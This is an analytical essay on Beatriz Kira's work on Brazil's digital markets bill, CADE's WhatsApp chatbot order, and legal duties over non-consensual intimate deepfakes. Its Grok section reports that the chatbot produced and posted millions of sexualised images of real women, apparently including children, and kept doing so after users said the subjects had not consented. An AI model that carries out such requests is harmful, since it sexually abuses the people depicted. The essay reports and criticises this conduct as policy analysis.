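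Kira attributes much of the difficulty to agencies' limited capacity (their resources and skills) and limited autonomy (their independence from politicians and industry). The ANPD had started with 30 staff and was part of the president's office until June 2022. One interviewee thought it could carry out only 10% of its ideal agenda. Its weakness gave it a reason to seek partners but made it harder to keep pace with them. Officials across the four bodies also had little training in digital law.

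The explanation is plausible, but the interviews took place two months before the bodies published their final disagreements, so they are not direct evidence of what caused those disagreements. Kira cautiously says that capacity "may explain" the differences. The MPF also has a much broader mandate than the ANPD, so the two might have disagreed regardless of staffing.

CADE, Brazil's competition authority, left most of the analysis in the case to the ANPD, and so did little of the integration that Kira and colleagues had recommended in 2021. Her 2024 suggestions were modest: duties to consult, fixed channels for sharing information, and clear procedures for starting joint work. The interviewees opposed a single digital regulator, partly because they thought a company would find it harder to capture several agencies than one. Kira points out that they also stood to lose power under a single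 regulator.

### Her case for the digital markets bill

The government sent Bill 4675/2025 to Congress in September 2025. It would add ex ante regulation to Brazil's competition law, meaning rules that bind a company before anyone has shown wrongdoing. CADE, the competition authority, now works mainly ex post, investigating a practice and punishing the company if it finds an abuse.

In a 2025 article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Kira used CADE's Google Shopping case to argue for change. The European Commission had fined Google for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. CADE investigated similar conduct for more than five years. Its commissioners split evenly, and the president's casting vote cleared Google for lack of evidence of harm in Brazil. Kira argued that the case showed ex post enforcement is too slow for digital markets and poorly suited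 to power that comes from data, user lock-in and linked services.

She also presents the bill as industrial policy. Brazil has 19 start-ups worth a billion dollars or more, but they are modest by world standards. She expects local companies to grow if a few foreign ones control less of the market, but she offers no example of a country where such a law has had that result.

She discloses in the article that she had consulted for the Ministry of Finance on competition in digital markets. The ministry's 2024 report laid the groundwork for the bill. She says the views are her own, but she is better read as an informed supporter than as an outside assessor.

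Kira stresses that Brazil did not copy the EU's Digital Markets Act. An earlier bill from 2022, often called the "Brazilian DMA", came much closer. *Unpacking Brazil's Latest Effort to Regulate Digital Markets*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise places the new bill nearer to German and British law.

| | Brazil's bill | EU Digital Markets Act | Germany's Section 19a | UK regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
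| **Choosing companies** | Revenue floor, then a judgment about the whole group's power | Mainly size thresholds, tied to specific services | A judgment that the company has "paramount significance" across markets | Revenue floor, then a judgment about "strategic market status" |
| **Duties** | CADE chooses them for each company from an open list | One list applies to every designated company | The authority decides which practices to prohibit | The authority writes conduct requirements and can make wider interventions |
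| **Defences** | Mainly security, other legal duties and technical need | Little room for arguments about efficiency | The company can justify its conduct | The company can show benefits that outweigh the harm |
| **Start** | Not yet law | Duties since March 2024 | January 2021 | January 2025 |

Victor Oliveira Fernandes, a CADE commissioner writing in a personal capacity, gives a practical reason for tailored duties. A list of duties that applied automatically would probably overwhelm CADE, which would have to supervise several giant companies at once. CADE has long experience, however, of negotiating commitments with one company at a time. This fits Kira's findings about capacity in the WhatsApp case. But a company with many lawyers can draw out a negotiation, and Fernandes warns that weak negotiated duties could leave an "enforcement vacuum".

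### Google under the bill

If a Brazilian price-comparison site complained that Google places its own shopping results first, CADE's new digital markets unit would start by checking the revenue of Google's corporate group. A group qualifies for scrutiny if it earns more than R$50 billion a year worldwide (about US$10 billion at Kira's exchange rate) or R$5 billion in Brazil. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earns far more than the worldwide threshold.

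The unit must show that the group, besides having enough revenue, controls access to an ecosystem of connected products or the way that ecosystem works, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, the Chamber's report on the approved text. The group must also have every feature on a further list, which includes power from network effects, other businesses that depend on it, control of significant data, and little effective competition. CADE's Tribunal, which already decides its cases, would then vote on whether to designate Alphabet as "systemically relevant". Designation would not be a finding that Google had broken the law. A July 2026 draft shortened the designation from ten years to six, according to MLex's *Brazil's digital markets bill advances in Congress with modifications* (2026).

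A separate proceeding would determine Google's duties. Under the government's original list, the unit could propose that Google disclose how it ranks results and stop favouring its own shopping service. CADE would hold a public consultation, and Google could object that the duties would weaken security or prevent a product from working properly. The Tribunal would then decide, and could limit the duties to search and shopping, excluding Gmail. CADE would not first have to prove the harm in Brazil that it failed to establish in the earlier case.

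### The case against the bill

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research group that generally favours case-by-case enforcement, has published the most detailed criticism. Manne, Oliveira Neto and Auer (2026) argue in *Digital Overreach* that existing law already works. In December 2025 CADE reached settlements with Apple and Google. Apple agreed to allow rival app stores and other payment systems on its phones, and to let developers tell users about cheaper offers elsewhere. ICLE's donors include companies with a stake in such rules, on both sides of the question.

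The settlements are good evidence that CADE can obtain substantial changes without the bill. They are weaker evidence that it can do so quickly, because Apple settled three years after the online retailer Mercado Libre complained. Apple had also already opened its phones to rival app stores in the EU under the Digital Markets Act, so ex ante rules abroad may have made it easier for Apple to concede in Brazil.

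Manne and colleagues also point out that CADE has never found a company guilty of the kinds of conduct the bill covers, which they take as a sign that the problem is unproven. Kira concludes from much the same record that the existing enforcement tool is faulty. The Google Shopping case cannot settle this disagreement. CADE cleared Google on a tied vote, citing a lack of evidence, and it may have missed a real harm or been right that there was none.

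Their European evidence is suggestive but early. After the Digital Markets Act forced changes to Google Maps, related searches rose by 21%, but competing services gained no traffic. Amazon's search results showed 18% fewer products. The 5.5% loss to consumers they cite comes from a study of removing Amazon's own-brand products altogether, which goes well beyond a ban on favouring them. Brazil would choose duties company by company, so it could avoid some that had failed in Europe. But it could also choose the same ones, and a badly judged duty would do the same harm even if CADE had chosen it for a specific company.

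American retaliation is a separate risk. ICLE's *Brazil's Gatekeeper Bill Gets a Tuneup, Not a Rethink* reports a government estimate that CADE would designate five to ten companies, most of them probably American. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill discriminatory in *U.S. Chamber Warns Brazil's Proposed Digital Platform Legislation Would Harm Consumers* (2026). In another piece for the Chamber, Kolios linked the bill to a US investigation into Brazil's trade practices and to tariffs that then stood at 50%. Kira answers that the bill came from two years of consultation and was not a reaction to the trade dispute. Her answer defends the government's motives, but the US could still retaliate.

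Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. If many Brazilian developers start using rival app stores and pay lower fees because of the Apple settlement, the case for new powers weakens. If few do, or if CADE's next large case again takes five years, Kira's argument gets stronger. Results from Germany and the UK would be more informative than those from the EU, because Brazil has borrowed more from German and British methods. The most useful measures would be prices, the entry of new companies and how often users switch, which are harder to count than extra clicks but more informative.

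### From the Chamber to the Senate

The Chamber passed the bill on 3 December 2026 by 311 votes to 160, according to SOT's *Câmara aprova projeto para regular concorrência em mercados digitais* (2026). It had fast-tracked the bill in March, and its leaders had hoped to vote before the July recess. ICLE acknowledges that the rapporteur's pre-vote rewrite adopted many of the safeguards ICLE wanted, but objects that CADE could still impose duties without proving harm.

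Deputies rejected several amendments that would have changed the bill's basic design, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. One would have allowed designation only after CADE had convicted the company in a final decision, which would have largely restored the ex post approach. Others would have limited designation to a single company instead of its whole group, closed the list of possible duties, or let Congress make the final decision on each designation. The bill now goes to the Senate.

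### Rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp

CADE has meanwhile used its existing powers in a dispute about AI. In October 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, changed its terms for businesses that use WhatsApp to message customers. The change shut out companies whose main product is a general-purpose AI chatbot, while Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. Two chatbot companies that serve Brazilians, Luzia and Zapia, complained to CADE. In January 2026, days before the new terms were due to apply to existing services, CADE opened an inquiry and ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated. Meta said the chatbots strained systems it had built for other purposes.

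Kira's works described here all predate CADE's order, so this paragraph applies her ideas rather than reporting her opinion of it. Under the 2021 theory, excluding rival assistants from WhatsApp matters because conversations are data. If only Meta's assistant can reach people inside an app that so many Brazilians use, it collects questions and corrections that its rivals do not, and may improve faster. Allowing outside chatbots also raises a privacy concern, because each one means another company receives people's messages. CADE would need the ANPD's help to weigh that concern, and the 2021 case suggests that such help still depends too much on personal connections.

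The order partly supports the critics, because CADE acted within months under current law. But the order was provisional, and CADE would still have to prove an infringement to punish Meta. Under the bill, CADE could designate Meta and require it to let rival chatbots connect to WhatsApp for as long as the designation lasted. Meta might be able to charge the rivals for connecting. The left-wing party PSOL tried to remove that possibility from the bill, but the Chamber rejected the change.

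## Intimate deepfakes and the duties of platforms and AI companies

In her work on deepfakes, Kira examines what AI tools may produce and who has to prevent the abuse. She focuses on non-consensual intimate deepfakes (NCIDs), which are synthetic or altered intimate images of real people, made or shared without their consent. She considers the common name "deepfake porn" a mistake, because the images are a form of sexual abuse.

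In January 2024, intimate deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media. One post drew 47 million views in the 17 hours before the platform removed it. Kira's journal article *When non-consensual intimate deepfakes go viral*, published that year, calls the UK's Online Safety Act insufficient. She gave a talk with the same title, and its abstract appears in Kossowska's *Sussex AI Seminar X Beatriz Kira* (2024). She also wrote an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, *Deepfakes, the Weaponisation of AI Against Women and Possible Solutions* (2024).

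### One rule for real and fake images

Kira argues that the harm does not depend on how the image was made. A woman whose face appears on a fabricated nude loses privacy and dignity much as she would if a real photograph had leaked, and she may suffer the same anxiety and depression. If she is a politician, the abuse may discourage other women from running for office. Kira bases these claims on existing research about real images and does not compare the two groups of victims directly. But her argument requires only that the harms be similar, and she calls them "the same or comparable".

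Women are the main targets of intimate deepfakes. Kira cites an industry count of 14,678 deepfake videos, 96% of them non-consensual intimate content. On the top five deepfake pornography sites, everything the analysts examined targeted women. The count dates from 2019, before people could produce a convincing picture by typing a request, and it covered only videos that one company found online. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt studied model files that people share online to make an image generator reproduce a particular person, and found that 96% of them targeted women. The match with the 2019 figure is a coincidence, since that figure is the share of deepfake videos that were intimate.

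Kira then looked at the policies of three major social media platforms. Their rules clearly covered synthetic images of child sexual abuse, but not synthetic intimate images of adults. TikTok, for example, banned behaviour that "harasses, humiliates, threatens, or doxxes anyone" without mentioning intimate or AI-generated images, so moderators had to judge whether the rule covered a fake nude.

Kira wants platforms to ban all non-consensual intimate images, real or synthetic, in one explicit rule. With a separate deepfake policy, moderators would first have to decide whether an image was fake, which is difficult to do consistently, and images covered by neither policy would stay up. She takes as a model Meta's 2024 promise to remove content that breaks its rules whether a person or an AI made it.

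Kira acknowledges that good wording does not guarantee enforcement. Meta's system closed a report about an AI-generated nude of an Indian public figure after 48 hours without anyone reviewing it, while Meta removed a similar image of an American. She asks whether the company puts fewer resources into Global South countries. Two cases are too few to answer her question, but they support her call for faster review and priority reporting channels for victims.

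A rule based on consent is hard to apply because nobody can tell from a picture whether its subject agreed to it. Software can detect nudity but not consent, so a platform that relies on software alone will also delete lawful pictures, including those that adult performers post of themselves. Relying on reports encourages people to file false ones. Removing too many intimate pictures probably does less harm than removing too much political speech, but it still harms people who have done nothing wrong.

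### Why removal is not enough

Kira criticises the Online Safety Act's approach to these images because it relies on platforms' inconsistent policies and concentrates on removing content after the harm has happened.

Sharing an intimate deepfake is illegal in the UK whatever a platform's terms say, but the terms still affect how platforms respond. Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer at University College London, told a House of Lords hearing that platforms can avoid difficult judgments about criminal law by enforcing terms that ban more than the law does. He credited Kira with the idea of this "bypass strategy" and warned that it suppresses lawful speech, as recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Online Safety Act* (2025). The strategy protects victims only if the terms clearly cover synthetic images.

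Removal is difficult partly for technical reasons. At the same hearing, Dan Sexton of the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that combats child sexual abuse images, explained how platforms find copies of a known image. Experts confirm that the image is abusive, software turns the file into a number, and platforms compare new uploads with a list of such numbers. Some versions also catch near-duplicates. The method works for any kind of image, including intimate ones, but somebody must first find and confirm the original. It can therefore miss images from a tool that makes a new picture for every request. Classifiers that look for unknown material can help, though they make mistakes, and Kira warns that detection could lead to an arms race.

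She therefore looks at the whole "deepfake stack", the chain of tools and services involved in making a deepfake and getting it to an audience. People who create or share the images should face criminal liability. Social media platforms should adopt the single rule and the faster reporting already described. Developers of generative AI, and companies that offer it to the public, should have a legal duty to stop their tools from producing intimate deepfakes. That means building safeguards into the product and having content rules at least as detailed as those of the large platforms. In 2024, she noted, OpenAI only told users not to compromise "the privacy of others" or promote illegal activity, and gave no details of enforcement.

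Payment firms, hosts and search engines also have some control over deepfake services. HIIG's *Unwillingly naked*, an article from a Berlin internet research institute, cites Kira's 2024 work for the idea of making these companies withdraw their support. Search engines are an obvious place to start, since ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* reports that searches for "deepnude", "nudify" and "undress app" on Google, Yahoo and Bing all led to such a tool within the first 20 results.

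Kira would ban the creation of "all forms of intimate deepfakes", which is broader than her concern with consent requires. A blanket ban is easier to build into software because the tool does not have to check whether the person depicted agreed. It would also stop an adult from making such an image of herself. That restriction seems minor on a general-purpose chatbot but is harder to justify for a service that can verify consent.

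### Her evidence to Parliament

Kira also gave evidence at the Lords hearing, in September 2025, but about recommendation systems, not deepfakes. Ofcom had proposed that platforms withhold possibly illegal content from recommended feeds until they had checked it. Kira thought this was unlikely to address the core problem. Recommendation systems promote whatever holds people's attention, and most of that is lawful. Holding back a suspicious post is content moderation, which large platforms already do.

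Her main example was the riots that followed a knife attack in Southport in 2024. Many people who shared false rumours about the attacker believed them, so they committed no offence. Ofcom's proposed crisis protocols covered only certain kinds of illegal content, and she wanted them to cover rapid amplification of any kind. She also suggested keeping livestreams out of recommendations while they are live, to give moderators time to catch up.

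Her objection is weaker for intimate deepfakes, because sharing them is illegal and so Ofcom's proposal would cover them. The proposal could have slowed the spread of the Swift images if platforms had flagged them early. Her criticism of Ofcom's codes applies more directly. A company that follows the codes counts as complying with the Act, and the codes largely describe what big platforms already do. Kira said they therefore work as a ceiling, giving companies little incentive to look for new risks, such as those from an image tool they have just released.

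The hearing followed a submission to a House of Commons committee in December 2024, Kira, Asser and colleagues' *Written evidence*. It asked for:

- a "break-the-glass" mechanism in Ofcom's codes, so that platforms would adjust their recommendations quickly in a crisis
- technical access for Ofcom to audit recommendation algorithms
- a statutory duty on platforms to assess and reduce the risks of those algorithms
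- audits by outside experts, including public-interest researchers
- legal protection for researchers who test the systems

*Sussex Law Academic Invited to give Evidence at House of Lords* (Stanley, 2025) reports that the Commons committee quoted the submission extensively. The committee's report called the Act "already out of date" on generative AI, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. The government accepted almost all of the committee's conclusions but almost none of its recommendations, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

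### Grok

Around New Year 2026, people on X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Grok had an account on X, so it could make an image and publish it there. Kira's essay had treated making and spreading as separate stages, with AI firms responsible for the first and platforms for the second, but here companies under the same owner did both.

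BISI's *Deepfake Regulation Accelerates After Grok Controversy* gives two estimates of how many sexualised images Grok produced. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found more than three million in under two weeks, over 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted about 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 1.8 million of them probably sexualised images of women. Computer Weekly reported a study by the research group AI Forensics, covering 25 December to 1 January, in which 53% of the sampled images showed people in "minimal attire" and 81% of those showed people who appeared to be women. These figures don't measure how many images were illegal, because a picture of an adult in an ordinary bikini may fall outside the UK offence.

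Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Within days, X said it had stopped Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that the fix covered Grok's public replies but not the Grok assistant on X, and that users in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear on 15 January. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok while Brazil was still weighing its response, according to Figueiredo, Santiago and Brandstätter (2026) in *X's Grok deepfake controversy exposes fragmented global online safety enforcement*.

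The gap that Kira had predicted appeared in February. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot at all if it lets people interact only with the chatbot, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Ofcom could therefore investigate X, where users shared the images, but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app. For the app, it could consider only whether xAI needed age checks to keep children away from pornography.

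In 2024 Kira wrote that the Act's definitions "likely exclude" generative tools. That was slightly too broad, since the Grok account on X was within Ofcom's reach. In a submission that December, she noted more precisely that Ofcom applied the Act to chatbots that search the web or let users share results with one another. The UK's data protection regulator partly filled the gap by opening an investigation into how X and xAI developed Grok and whether they built in safeguards.

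The Grok case also supports her point about removal. Moderators cannot keep up with a tool that produces millions of images, and victims have usually been harmed before anyone takes a picture down. The case gives less support to her complaint about ambiguous platform policies, because the central failure was that the product carried out the requests, and a clearer rule for users would not have fixed that.

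Ofcom had made no provisional finding in its investigation into X by October 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the case now focuses on X's duties over illegal content. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters findings that Grok was still generating sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented.

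### What the law covers now

Parliament has closed several of the gaps Kira identified. The criminal offences in this table apply in England and Wales.

| | June 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Person who makes the image** | No specific offence if the subject is an adult and nobody shares it | Creating or requesting it without consent is a crime |
| **Platform that spreads it** | Duties in the Online Safety Act, not yet in force | Must assess risks and remove images swiftly; a 2026 law adds a 48-hour limit and a duty to stop re-uploads |
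| **Company that supplies the tool** | Probably outside the Online Safety Act | Making or supplying a tool for this use is a crime; ministers can set further duties |
| **Site that hosts the tool** | No specific duty over such tools | Can face prosecution if it knows about the tool and does not promptly remove it |

The UK offence of creating intimate deepfakes without consent took effect on 6 February 2026. According to *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, Parliament had passed it the previous summer, and the Grok scandal prompted the government to bring it into force. *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a legal preprint, had criticised UK law for leaving creation lawful. The offence matters to victims whose abusers create images but do not share them. But prosecutors must identify each user and prove that the person shown did not consent,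 which they cannot do in millions of cases. Kira's claim that criminal law is insufficient without duties on companies still looks right.

Ministers also said in January that they would make creating and requesting such images "priority offences" under the Online Safety Act. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) confirms this. Platforms must act against priority offences in advance, which fits Kira's emphasis on prevention. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) describes the 48-hour limit and the duty to stop re-uploads, both part of the Crime and Policing Act. A fixed deadline helps victims, but it also gives platforms a reason to delete images when they cannot establish consent in time. In September, Ofcom (2026) told companies they had only weeks left to adopt measures against the spread of intimate images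 and deepfakes.

The biggest change is that, since 29 June, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence to make, adapt or supply something that a reasonable person would consider to be for generating intimate images of people. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. A defendant is not guilty if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent.

This defence gives companies a strong reason to build in the safeguards Kira wants. The offence is narrower than her blanket ban because it depends on consent. It also fits a "nudify" app much better than a general chatbot, whose maker can say the chatbot has many other purposes. Kira asked for a duty that applies to every public tool before anyone uses it to do harm, and a regulator could enforce that duty without proving what the tool was for.

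Parliament has left much of that to ministers. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* says the same Act makes it an offence to supply a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content, and lets the technology secretary make regulations to reduce the risks of illegal AI-generated content. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) overstates this power to make rules when it says chatbots are already required to protect users from such content. How close the UK comes to Kira's proposal will depend on the regulations.

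EU law had a similar gap. Kira thought the Digital Services Act probably excluded generative tools, and she criticised the AI Act for requiring labels on deepfakes but no content moderation by the tools that make them. Labels do little to help a woman depicted in a fake nude. The European Commission's Grok inquiry, which began on 26 January, also targets X as a platform, examining whether it assessed the risks before adding the chatbot. In March 2026 the EU's Council and Parliament each backed adding a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images to the AI Act.

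### Models on people's own computers

None of these duties works well when no company runs the tool. Kira calls open-source models a significant challenge because people can download and use them without the developer's knowledge or approval. This makes it hard to say who should moderate the results. She recommends that governments build expertise in the safety of these models, but this is the least developed part of her proposal.

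Hawkins and colleagues identified almost 35,000 deepfake models that anyone could download, mostly from the site Civitai, and counted nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. Somebody with a good home computer needs as few as 20 pictures of a person and 15 minutes to make a new model. Many models had descriptions indicating that their makers intended them for intimate images, although the hosting sites' terms prohibited this.

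The new UK offence covers part of this trade. It applies to adapting a tool as well as making one, and to electronic files, so someone who uploads a model for undressing a named actress could face prosecution, though the developer of the underlying general model probably could not. Hosts must act once they know what they are storing, so victims and regulators can notify them. An anonymous uploader abroad is much harder to reach, and deleting the file from the site does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. For images made with those copies, the available controls are prosecuting the people who make the images and having platforms remove them quickly.
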